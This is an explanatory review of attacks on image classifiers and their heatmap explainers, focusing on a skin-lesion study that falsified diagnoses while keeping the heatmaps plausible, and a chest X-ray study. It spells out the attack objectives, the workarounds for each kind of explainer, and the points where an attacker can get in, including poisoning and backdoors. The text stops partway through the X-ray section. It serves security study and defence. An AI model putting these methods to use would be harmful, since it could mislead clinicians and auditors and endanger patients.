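# Security risks of image classifiers in health care, connected devices and self-driving systems when explanations are used to justify decisions

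## Image classifiers, their explanations and what an attacker can change

An image classifier assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "melanoma" or "stop sign". Hospitals use classifiers on scans, camera makers build them into devices that recognise people and vehicles, and driving systems use them to identify road signs. Most are neural networks with millions of parameters, so nobody can work out from the parameters why a classifier produced a particular label. Developers therefore often add an explainer, which is a method or a second model that produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the label. If the heatmap highlights the mole or the road sign, the person checking it has some reason to accept the label. However, an attacker may be able to control both the label and the heatmap, and then the person checking them finds nothing wrong.

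Many researchers hoped that explanations would make attacks easier to catch. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of explanation methods under attack, describes the expectation that heatmaps could expose manipulated images and tampered models. This hope had some basis, since *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives examples in which an ordinary attack, aimed only at the label, also visibly displaces the heatmap. But the same researchers then built an attack that targets both the label and the heatmap.

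### What the classifier and the explainer compute

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. A photograph of a mole might receive 0.91 for "benign" and 0.09 for "melanoma". The explainer takes the same image and returns a map that scores the importance of each pixel, or each small region, to that output. Zhang and colleagues focus on explainers that developers can add to a finished classifier without rebuilding it, and sort them into four kinds.

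The simplest kind uses input gradients. It measures how much the score for the label would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker:

$$m = \left| \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_c(x)$ is the score for label $c$, and $m$ is the heatmap. The calculation takes little computation because it uses back-propagation, which developers also use to train the network. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image, so a pixel can have a gradient near zero even though blacking out the whole region around it would change the label.

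Class activation maps (CAM) draw on the inside of the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for many years, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern such as a texture or an edge. CAM takes the last stack and adds the grids together, weighting each by how strongly it counts towards the label:

$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$$

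The value $a_k[i,j]$ is the response of grid $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $w_{k,c}$ is that grid's weight for label $c$. Software then stretches the result over the image, producing soft blobs of colour. CAM works only on networks whose last layers have a particular form. Its successor, Grad-CAM, removes that restriction by deriving the weights from gradients. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 medical imaging studies and found that Grad-CAM recurred throughout them and that experts had not evaluated most of the heatmaps.

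A trained masking model is a second neural network that draws the heatmap. During training, it learns to mark a small, smooth region of the image. The classifier should still give its label with high confidence when only that region remains, and should lose confidence when that region is removed. After training, the masking model produces a heatmap quickly, in a single pass and without the classifier. The heatmap is therefore one network's prediction about another, and it can differ from what the classifier actually relies on.

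The remaining kind of explanation covers regions of the image with noise or blur and searches for the smallest area whose loss makes the score drop sharply. This is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by evidence, but it needs a new search for every image. A half-covered photograph also resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because of the cover rather than the loss of what lies under it.

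These methods often disagree about the same image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this type relies on assumptions, and they cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both rank the features identically. Heatmaps can also change without an attack. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested two CAM-style methods on simulated mammograms. The heatmaps changed notably with the X-ray dose and the rotation of the image, while the model's accuracy held steady. A plausible heatmap may also be imprecise. According to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 radiology paper by Savage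 and colleagues, most heatmap methods located a collapsed lung no better than a baseline that marked the same average spot on every X-ray. These weaknesses probably help attackers, since people who are used to imprecise heatmaps have less reason to question a manipulated one.

### How attackers alter an image and how researchers score the result

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to see, that an attacker computes to alter a model's output. The computation is similar to training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the model, a little at a time, until the model gives the label the attacker wants. A combined attack uses the same calculation to target the heatmap as well as the label.

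To keep the change hard to notice, researchers usually cap it. The common rule is that no pixel may move further than a limit, written $\varepsilon$, from its original value:

$$\|x_* - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $x_\circ$ is the original image and $x_*$ the altered one. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 5 would let a pixel of value 120 end up anywhere between 115 and 125. The limit is a stand-in for invisibility and does not guarantee it: the same change can vanish in a busy street scene and show up on a smooth grey scan.

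Whether an attack that works in the laboratory would also work on a product depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which pixels to change. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, or works from a substitute model and hopes that the altered image also fools the real one. Zhang and colleagues assume white-box access to both the classifier and the explainer. They call this realistic because an attacker could train a substitute classifier and derive a substitute explainer from it, but they left black-box attacks to further work. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, cites methods developed by others that manipulate explanations without access to the model.

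Two measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the label the attacker wanted. It covers only the label, so researchers often compare heatmaps using intersection over union (IoU), the area where two marked regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the original image's heatmap marks 100 pixels, the altered image's heatmap marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the total area is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels and the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. Identical regions score 1, and regions with no overlap score 0. Real heatmaps have shades, so the score also depends on how strong a colour researchers choose to count as "marked".

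The intersection over union (IoU) an attacker needs between the heatmaps from before and after the attack depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a false label to appear with its usual heatmap needs an IoU near 1, while one who wants to discredit a correct label needs an IoU near 0.

### Who uses a heatmap to justify a decision

A clinician may use a heatmap to confirm a finding. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that introduced the software Lunit INSIGHT CXR in January 2025. It adds a heatmap and a table of findings to the viewer doctors already use for X-rays. If the software rates an X-ray as normal, the doctor may act on that result at once, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. Doctors liked the heatmap when it pointed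 to a single abnormality. When it highlighted many areas, one doctor was left "scratching my head" and could not decide. A doctor who thought the heatmap looked wrong could wait and ask for the radiologist's report early. Radiologists still read every X-ray, and the clinic can recall patients, so a manipulated result there would more likely delay care than remain undetected.

An operator reviewing an intruder alert from a camera has a quicker choice to make. The operator sends a guard if the heatmap covers a human figure, and dismisses the alert or switches to the live picture if it covers a swaying branch.

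An auditor or accident investigator examines heatmaps after the fact, with time to study them and usually with many images. If a heatmap highlighted an advertising board instead of the stop sign beside it, the investigator would suspect that the model had learned the wrong cue, and would demand retraining or withhold approval. If the heatmaps look sensible, the model may pass.

The best evidence on how often real products show users an explanation comes from medicine, and some of it is getting old. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Giving no explanation was more common than any single form of explanation. Triage products, which flag urgent cases so that a specialist reads them sooner, made up 59% of the total, and these do not mark locations on the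 image. Among products that did give an explanation, marking a location was by far the most common form; five described the finding in words, five gave measurements and one showed similar past cases. The market has grown a good deal since. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* puts the FDA's list at 1,357 AI devices, 780 of them for interpreting images and signals, but does not break these down by explanation.

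Some current medical imaging products display heatmaps. In April 2026, the FDA cleared an updated version of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a mammography product that marks suspicious areas with a heatmap and gives each breast a score (FDA, 2026). Physicians are supposed to open it only after their own first reading. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes authorised products that lay heatmaps over tissue slides, including Paige Prostate. A manufacturer may offer a heatmap in one market and withhold it in another. Lunit's chest X-ray software displays one in the Singapore clinic, but its American triage version is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions" of an image, according to the FDA summary reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics.

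McNamara and colleagues group these products' boxes and heatmaps together by what the user sees on the screen. Some of these marks may be the direct output of a model that detects lesions, rather than an explanation computed after a model has assigned a label. A laboratory attack on Grad-CAM may therefore not work on them.

The medical counts don't apply to connected cameras, so the operator described above is hypothetical. For self-driving cars, the evidence is an argument rather than a count. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) argue in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that nobody can read explanations while a car is driving itself, and that an attacker there mainly wants the wrong label. However, developers may well study the heatmaps later to find out why the car erred, so an attacker who manipulates the explanations would mainly need to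 deceive them, not the passenger.

### Label, heatmap or both

An attack can change the label, the heatmap, both or neither. The table simplifies a scheme from Vadillo and colleagues.

| | Heatmap unchanged | Heatmap changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Label unchanged** | No visible effect. The classifier's ordinary mistakes remain. | Explanation-only attack. The user rejects a correct label or acts on the wrong part of the image; an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about the model. |
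| **Label changed** | Combined attack that holds the heatmap still. A false label arrives with the heatmap the user expects, and a melanoma goes home as a benign mole. | If the attacker picks a heatmap that fits the false label, the user sees evidence for the mistake. If the heatmap merely drifts, as in an attack on the label alone, the user may get a warning. |

An unchanged heatmap can support a changed label because it shows where the important pixels are, not how the classifier used them. A red patch over a mole is as compatible with "benign" as with "melanoma". When both labels concern the same object, the attacker does not need to move the heatmap.

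Vadillo and colleagues point out that changing only the heatmap can still lead to the wrong treatment, even when the diagnosis is correct. An attacker could also make a sound model look prejudiced or hide the prejudice in a flawed one. There is some experimental evidence that people reading scans can be misled, from a study cited by Lago and colleagues in which deliberately wrong computer marks worsened readers' performance.

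The user's knowledge limits what an attacker can change unnoticed. Vadillo and colleagues argue that almost any attack can fool a novice, whereas an expert can be fooled only in ambiguous cases, such as when a picture contains two objects and the heatmap highlights the minor one. They define an expert partly as someone who notices a wrong label or explanation, an assumption about people that they did not test. They also describe a case that fits this assumption poorly, in which a doctor has already reached the wrong diagnosis and the attack makes the model give the same one.

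### Where an attacker can get in

A heatmap on a screen is the end of a chain that begins in front of the lens. Tampering with the scene or with a file affects particular images. Tampering further along can affect every image the product handles from then on. The possible points of entry are these:

- The scene. An attacker places a sticker or an object in front of the camera and needs no access to any computer. Baniecki and Biecek cite printed patches that cause misclassification and solid objects that a classifier mislabels from several viewpoints. The change has to survive distance, angle and light.
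- The image file. Between the camera and the classifier, an attacker with access to storage or the network can set each pixel exactly. Laboratory attacks under a pixel limit presuppose this kind of control.
- The model. Someone who can retrain or replace the classifier can leave its labels almost as they were and still change its explanations. A supplier, an insider or an intruder in the update process might have that opportunity.
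- The training data. Poisoned examples can distort a model before anyone installs it, or plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a chosen trigger. The attacker needs to reach the data and may never touch the product.
- The explainer. An attacker can leave the classifier alone and substitute an explainer that matches its outputs while giving more respectable reasons for them. Baniecki and Biecek call this trust manipulation.
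- The display. Software has to draw the heatmap over the image, and an intruder who controls that software could paint any heatmap at all. This is an inference from how such systems fit together, and it would be an ordinary computer intrusion that requires no knowledge of neural networks.

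## A skin-cancer classifier: a false diagnosis with a normal heatmap

Researchers were able to disrupt heatmaps before they could control them. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) presented an explanation-only attack, in which small changes to an image produce a very different heatmap without changing the label. One worry was that this could mislead a doctor who uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. But an attacker who wants a clinic to dismiss a melanoma as a harmless mole also has to change the label and keep the heatmap from revealing the change.

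Zhang and colleagues built an attack that does both. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020, in what they call the first systematic study of the security of classifiers paired with explainers. Most of their tests used everyday photographs, and one used photographs of skin lesions. They ran all the models themselves in the laboratory and did not attack a deployed product or a clinic.

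### What the attack optimises

The attacker starts with an ordinary image $x_\circ$ and picks two targets, a false label $c_t$ and a heatmap $m_t$. In the main tests, $m_t$ was the heatmap that the explainer had produced before the attack. The attacker then looks for an altered image $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_x \;\; \underbrace{-\log f_{c_t}(x)}_{\text{prediction loss}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\| g(x) - m_t \|_2^2}_{\text{heatmap loss}} \qquad \text{subject to } \|x - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

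In the prediction loss, $f_{c_t}(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the false label. The loss is about 4.6 when this probability is 0.01, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. An ordinary attack reduces only this loss, which pushes the classifier towards the false label.

The heatmap loss is the sum of the squared differences, pixel by pixel, between $g(x)$, the explainer's heatmap for the altered image, and the target heatmap. If a pixel's importance should be 0.9, a value of 0.7 adds 0.04 to the loss, while a value of 0.1 adds 0.64. Squaring therefore penalises a few large differences more than many slight ones. That probably suits the attacker, since a person is more likely to notice a missing bright patch than a slightly paler heatmap.

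The weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses. If it is too small, the label changes but the heatmap drifts, while too large a value preserves the heatmap but may also keep the label from changing. The condition on the right is the usual limit on how much any pixel may change from its original value.

These aims seem contradictory because an explainer should show why the classifier chose its label, so a different label should come with a different heatmap. If explainers captured the classifier's reasons completely, an attacker might find no image that achieved both. The experiments therefore test how much the explainers reveal about the classifiers, as well as how easily someone can fool them.

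### Why the explainers needed different treatment

The combined attack changes the image in small steps, each time calculating how to adjust the pixel values to lower the sum. This works well if the heatmap changes smoothly with the pixels. CAM heatmaps do, because CAM adds up responses inside the network that change gradually with the image. Zhang and colleagues could therefore attack CAM without modifying the formula.

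This approach was harder to use with input gradients. Most image networks contain simple units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the prediction of such a network is piecewise linear, while its gradient heatmap is piecewise constant. Suppose that a label's score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in some pixel up to a certain point, and by 5 beyond it. The heatmap value for that pixel is 2 on one side of the point and 5 on the other. Away from that point, a slight change in brightness doesn't change the heatmap, so the attacker can't calculate which change would bring it closer to the heatmap they want. A tiny step across the boundary makes the heatmap jump, so gradient heatmaps are easy to disturb but hard to change in a chosen way. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a slightly rounded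 version of the ReLU in the attacker's calculations.

The direct attack often failed on the trained masking model, even though that model is itself a neural network. Its encoder summarises the image, and another part draws the heatmap from that summary. The finished heatmap alone gave the attack too little guidance, so Zhang and colleagues added a term to the sum that also steers the encoder's summary towards the false label.

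The explainer that covers parts of the image finds its heatmap by searching, not by a fixed formula, so the result may change each time the attacker alters the image. Repeating the full search after every small step would take far too long. The researchers alternated between adjusting the image, anticipating how the heatmap would respond, and updating an estimate of the heatmap.

All of these adaptations require the attacker to know which explainer the product uses. This matters when a second explainer examines the same image.

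### Results on everyday photographs

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, both standard designs at the time. For each classifier, they selected 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly, chose false labels at random, and tried to make the classifier assign them while keeping the heatmaps unchanged.

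The attack imposed the false label in 96% to 100% of attempts, depending on the classifier and the explainer. The rate was below 100% only against the explainer that searches by covering parts of the image. The classifiers' average confidence in the false label was at least 0.98 in every combination. An ordinary attack, aimed only at the label, succeeded every time, so controlling the heatmap as well lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points.

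The heatmaps stayed fairly close to the originals. Average intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.5 for all four explainers, the threshold above which Zhang and colleagues counted a heatmap as plausible. They borrowed this threshold from object detection. It is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.5 when they share two-thirds of their area, so a third of the highlighted region may have moved. On ResNet, however, the masking model's heatmaps reached 0.93, compared with 0.29 after an ordinary attack, and the search-based explainer's reached 0.65, compared with 0.21. Input gradients gave the lowest scores.

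The researchers also ran the attack against Grad-CAM, an explainer that appears often in medical imaging research. The attack produced the false label every time and, on average, changed the heatmaps about a third as much as an ordinary attack did. A version that slightly bends the image instead of changing pixel brightness also kept the heatmaps much closer to the originals than an attack on the label alone. The search-based explainer resisted this version better than the other explainers did.

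These classifiers are old, and many newer ones are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The new design did not remove the weakness, although many researchers considered transformers harder to fool, especially with an explainer attached. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on nine transformers and two explainers made for them, again using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack produced a wrong label every time, with IoU above 0.8 throughout, and preserved the heatmaps noticeably better than the 2020 attack did on the same models. However, it accepted any wrong label, which is an easier goal than imposing a particular one.

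A random false label on an everyday photograph is usually obviously wrong. If a classifier calls a dog a teapot, no heatmap will persuade anyone that it is right. The ImageNet tests therefore measure how far an attacker can control both the label and the heatmap, but they give little idea of whether a person would believe them. A wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion is much harder to spot.

### Results on skin lesions

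For their medical test, Zhang and colleagues used the disease classification task from the 2018 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a large public archive of skin images. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) report 159 submissions to this task in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*. Entrants had to assign each photograph one of seven diagnoses: melanoma, ordinary mole, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma or vascular lesion. The main dataset held about 10,000 images, diagnosed by expert consensus, repeated imaging or examination of tissue under a microscope.

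The classifier they attacked came from the second-place team and reached 82.27% weighted accuracy on images held back from training. Weighted accuracy is the average, across the seven diagnoses, of the share of cases the classifier gets right, so the most common diagnosis doesn't dominate the result. A classifier that called everything an ordinary mole would be right about most real patients but would score only one-seventh, or 14%.

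*Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Ensembles, Unscaled Multi-Crop Evaluation and Loss Weighting* (Gessert, Sentker and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry, which averaged the predictions of 54 networks. Each network examined 36 overlapping crops of every image. Zhang and colleagues describe their target as a model built on ResNet, which suggests that they attacked a single network rather than the whole entry. Fooling 54 networks at once, on many crops each, would probably be harder, but nobody tested this here.

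The heatmaps after the attack had an average IoU above 0.62 with the originals for all four explainers. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.62 share roughly three-quarters of their area. The table instead gives the average difference per pixel between the heatmaps before and after an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ImageNet columns are for ResNet.

| Explainer | ImageNet, ordinary attack | ImageNet, combined attack | Skin lesions, ordinary attack | Skin lesions, combined attack |
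|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Trained masking model | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Search by covering regions | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The combined attack left the skin heatmaps about as stable as those of the everyday photographs. The results could have differed, because lesion photographs resemble one another far more than photographs of dogs and teapots do, and the skin classifier has only seven labels.

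However, Zhang and colleagues report no attack success rate for the skin classifier. Their figures of 96% to 100% come from ImageNet and don't measure how often the attack changes a diagnosis. A low rate would be surprising, since the same method worked almost every time on classifiers with 1,000 labels. The researchers also don't break the results down by diagnosis, so it is unclear whether making the classifier label a melanoma as an ordinary mole is easier or harder than the reverse. Missing a melanoma is far more dangerous for the patient.

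### How the label can change while the heatmap stays put

A small example with CAM shows how this is possible. The image has two positions, left and right, and the network has two channels, which are internal grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Label A depends only on channel 1 and label B only on channel 2. Each label's score is the sum of its channel's responses over both positions, and its heatmap consists of those responses.

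Before the attack, channel 1 responds with [4, 0] and channel 2 with [1, 1]. The attacker then finds a change to the image that makes the channels swap responses.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score for A | Score for B | Winning label | Heatmap for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | [4, 0] | [1, 1] | 4 | 2 | A | [4, 0] |
| After | [1, 1] | [4, 0] | 2 | 4 | B | [4, 0] |

The classifier has changed its label from A to B, but the user sees the same bright patch on the left. The heatmap shows where the network responded most strongly, but not which pattern it responded to. If channel 1 detects an even border and channel 2 a ragged one, the network has switched from detecting an even border on the left to detecting a ragged one in the same place, which changes the diagnosis but not the heatmap.

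*DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises CAM methods for relying on a single label's score, since they can then miss manipulation that affects the other scores. In this example, though, looking at both labels would not help. Subtracting the losing label's heatmap from the winning label's gives [3, −1] both before and after the attack.

The example shows only that the arithmetic allows such a swap. In a real network with hundreds or thousands of channels, an attacker also has to find an image that causes the swap without changing any pixel by more than the limit. The experiments indicate that such images are common.

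Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could produce arbitrary heatmaps instead of preserving the original. In one test, the target heatmap was a rectangle or circle of random size, angle and position. The attack still made ResNet output a randomly chosen false label in 99% to 100% of attempts. With CAM, the new heatmaps differed from the target by only 0.04 per pixel on average, and from the original by 0.50. Input-gradient heatmaps were harder to control, differing by 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original.

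In another test, the target was a heatmap from an unrelated photograph of a different class. For example, the attacker might make the classifier label a picture of a dog as a teapot, with a heatmap matching that of a lorry picture. The classifier gave the false label every time with all four explainers, and the heatmaps closely resembled the targets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between prediction and explanation. The explainer describes only part of the classifier's behaviour, and an attacker can use whatever it leaves out to change the label. Their experiments support this quite well, because an attacker could hardly choose the label and the heatmap separately if one determined the other. The cause of the gap is less certain. Zhang and colleagues speculate that every explainer captures only one aspect of the network. Vadillo and colleagues describe another explanation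 from the literature, which attributes the gap to the jagged boundaries between labels. A small step near such a boundary can sharply change the direction of the gradient, and with it the heatmap. This explains well how the heatmap can change while the label stays the same, but it explains less well how the label can change while the heatmap stays the same. Vadillo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the gap also explains the weakness of models that learn to classify and explain together.

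Similar results have since appeared outside image classification. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that read signals such as electrocardiograms. In their example, they changed a heartbeat recording's label from normal to abnormal and made the explainer highlight a section of the signal that they had chosen. The joint formula alone worked poorly because an ordinary attack makes tiny changes all along a recording. Each change attracts a little attribution, so the explanation spreads out instead of picking out one short event. They proved that, under certain conditions, this spread grows with the length of the recording. They avoided it by confining their changes to short stretches of the signal.

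Wang and colleagues warn that a stable explanation is "a misleading proxy for decision robustness", but some developers use stability as a sign of quality. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for training fairer skin-lesion classifiers, calls a heatmap stable if an invisible change to the image leaves the highlighted region essentially unchanged. It screens out unstable heatmaps and uses the rest to edit training images. This is sensible for editing images, since an erratic heatmap is a poor guide to where the lesion is. But a successful combined attack also leaves the highlighted region essentially unchanged, so a similar screen would not reveal that the diagnosis had changed.

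### Deceiving one explainer seldom deceives another

If each explainer captures a different aspect of the network, an image that fools one should often fail to fool the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet by crafting images against each explainer and passing them to the other three. The deception transferred poorly, and the other explainers' heatmaps usually looked no closer to normal than after an ordinary attack.

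The detailed figures are less uniform than that. When images made to deceive the search-based explainer were tested on the masking model, their heatmaps differed from the originals by an average of 0.74 per pixel, against 0.22 for an ordinary attack. In CAM the figures were 0.34 and 0.22. An attacker who prepared for the wrong explainer could therefore be more conspicuous than one who ignored explanations. Images made to deceive CAM partly deceived the other two explainers as well. Their heatmaps differed from the originals by 0.13 in the masking model, against 0.22 for an ordinary attack, and by 0.18 in the search-based explainer, against 0.28. These differences are still large compared with the 0.05 that the same images achieved on CAM itself.

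A person who suspects tampering could therefore learn something by running a second explainer of a different type. But explainers also disagree when there is no attack, so a mismatch between two heatmaps is weak evidence of one. An attacker who knows about both explainers could also add both to the sum. Zhang and colleagues raise these problems when they suggest combining explainers as a defence. They also discuss other defences, including retraining the explainer and using an existing detection method called feature squeezing.

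### A bound for integrated gradients

Input gradients had the lowest IoU scores in the main test. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this was because the attack uses gradients to change the label, and it is hard to do that while leaving the gradients themselves unchanged. They examined this idea mathematically using a related explainer, integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients compare an image with a baseline, often an all-black image. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the image, adds up the gradients along the way, and assigns each pixel a share of the change in the score. These shares, called attributions, add up exactly to the total change.

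For their proof, Zhang and colleagues use the clean image as the baseline and the attacked image as the end point. Each attribution $a_i$ is then the contribution of pixel $i$ to the change that the attack caused:

$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) \;=\; \sum_i a_i \;\le\; \sum_i |a_i|$$

The left side is the change in the prediction, and the right side is the total change in attribution, with minus signs removed. Suppose only two pixels matter and their attributions are +5 and −4. The prediction changes by 5 − 4 = 1, while the total change in attribution is 5 + 4 = 9. The two sides are equal only if every contribution has the same sign. The change in the prediction cannot exceed the total change in attribution, so an attacker who wants a large change in the prediction must accept at least as large a change in the attributions.

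The researchers give two reasons why this does not rule out the attack. First, the change needed to alter the label may be much smaller than the change in the heatmap that would arouse suspicion. In the example, a change of 1 might be enough to alter the label, while a user might not notice until the total change in attribution reached 20, so the attack, with a total of 9, would succeed. Second, an attacker may find methods that depend less on gradients and so avoid much of the conflict.

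The bound probably offers even less protection in practice, because it applies to changes in a single label's score. A screen normally shows the heatmap for the winning label, which would be "benign" before the attack and "melanoma" after it. Suppose a black baseline image scores 0.5 for each label and the winning label scores 0.9 both times. The attributions in each heatmap then add up to 0.4, and the bound does not prevent the two heatmaps from being identical. The proof also uses the clean image as its baseline, whereas a product under attack would have only the altered image and a standard baseline.

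### What the tests left out

The attacker in these experiments had white-box access to both the classifier and the explainer. A hospital that buys a closed product doesn't publish either, but an insider at the manufacturer would have access to both, as would anyone attacking a product built from openly available models. Later attacks need less access. For example, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) combines a substitute model with queries to the real one.

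Zhang and colleagues used only digital images, which they could pass straight to the classifier. In a clinic, the change might also have to still work after the image is resized and compressed. The researchers did not try to change a diagnosis by putting something on a patient's skin, and their results give little indication of whether that would work.

No clinicians took part, so the study does not show how a dermatologist would respond. Zhang and colleagues themselves judged the heatmaps to be visually indistinguishable from the originals, and they support this with the similarity scores. Vadillo and colleagues point out that once people can see a model's output, the success of an attack depends on whether they can recognise and correct the error. A dermatologist who sees an obvious melanoma will probably reject the label "benign", however ordinary the heatmap looks. The attack is more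 worrying when the lesion is ambiguous, or when the user is a general practitioner or nurse who has come to rely on the software.

*When Background Matters* (2026), a later paper, attacks medical vision-language models, which process images and text together and can describe a scan in words. In one case, the attack changed the model's description from a possible mole-type lesion to a suspected malignant melanoma. In another, it changed the description of a brain scan from a possible tumour to completely normal. Based on human evaluations, the paper concludes that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive experts. However, the attack alters the text given to the model as well as the image, so the attacker needs control over more of the system than in the 2020 experiments.

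Finally, the similarity scores compare each heatmap with the clean image's heatmap, which the doctor never sees. The doctor can only judge whether the heatmap on the screen makes sense for this lesion and this diagnosis. An IoU of 0.62 may therefore understate the danger, because a heatmap that has moved substantially could still cover the lesion and look reasonable. It may also overstate the danger if the original heatmap was poor. *CAMEO* had to correct for rulers in its skin photographs, which would otherwise have dominated the heatmaps. An attack that preserved one of those uncorrected heatmaps would get an excellent IoU, but the doctor could see that it highlighted a ruler.

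## Chest X-rays: heatmaps that no longer follow the diagnosis

The skin-cancer experiments did not cover radiology, where some products already display heatmaps, and they assumed an attacker who knew the internals of both the classifier and the explainer. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) addresses both gaps. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the skin-cancer attack.) The researchers attacked chest X-ray classifiers they had trained themselves, then gave altered X-rays to a vendor's research prototype whose internals they could not see.

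The study's abstract cites 191,229 chest X-rays, all from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. The researchers used 191,027 of these only to train and tune the local classifiers, leaving 202 for the test set. The abstract also cites 7,022 brain MRI images, which the researchers used to repeat the experiments on a tumour classifier, with similar conclusions.

The researchers used two chest X-ray classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), oedema, and fluid around the lung. They tested seven explainers, including input gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

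### How to compute prediction-saliency correlation

Zhang, Chao and colleagues argue that a trustworthy heatmap should change when the prediction changes substantially, and stay put when the prediction stays put. They combine the two conditions in one number, the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). For each X-ray $i$, they record the prediction $p_i$ and the heatmap $m_i$, alter the X-ray, and record the new prediction $p_i'$ and heatmap $m_i'$. They then measure how far each has moved and calculate the correlation between the two movements across all the X-rays:

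$$\mathrm{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(\, D(p_i, p_i'),\; D(m_i, m_i')\,\big)$$

The distance $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of numbers that each add up to 1. A prediction of 67% for atelectasis is such a set, since it leaves 33% for "no atelectasis", and a heatmap becomes one if its pixel values are scaled to add up to 1. The divergence compares each set with the average of the two:

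$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12 \sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that do not overlap. In one of the study's examples, the attack lowered the predicted probability of atelectasis from 67.1% to 2%, a divergence of about 0.40. A drop from 67.1% to 60% would give a divergence of only about 0.004.

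PSC runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat anything above 0.5 as a high correlation. The invented figures below show what it captures and misses.

| Image | Change in prediction | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Heatmap C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **PSC** | | **1** | **1** | **0** |

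Heatmap A changes in step with the prediction, while heatmap C changes independently of it. Heatmap B also gets a perfect score, although it changes too little for a doctor to notice. This is because a correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not how large the changes are. It also requires some variation, so if an attack keeps every prediction almost constant, PSC will probably be close to 0 however the heatmaps change.

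The researchers also calculated PSC on X-rays that they had altered specifically to break the link between prediction and heatmap. A low PSC on these images shows that the attack worked, but not that heatmaps fail to follow the diagnosis in everyday use.

### Changing the diagnosis and keeping the heatmap

The study uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how far the diagnoses changed. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

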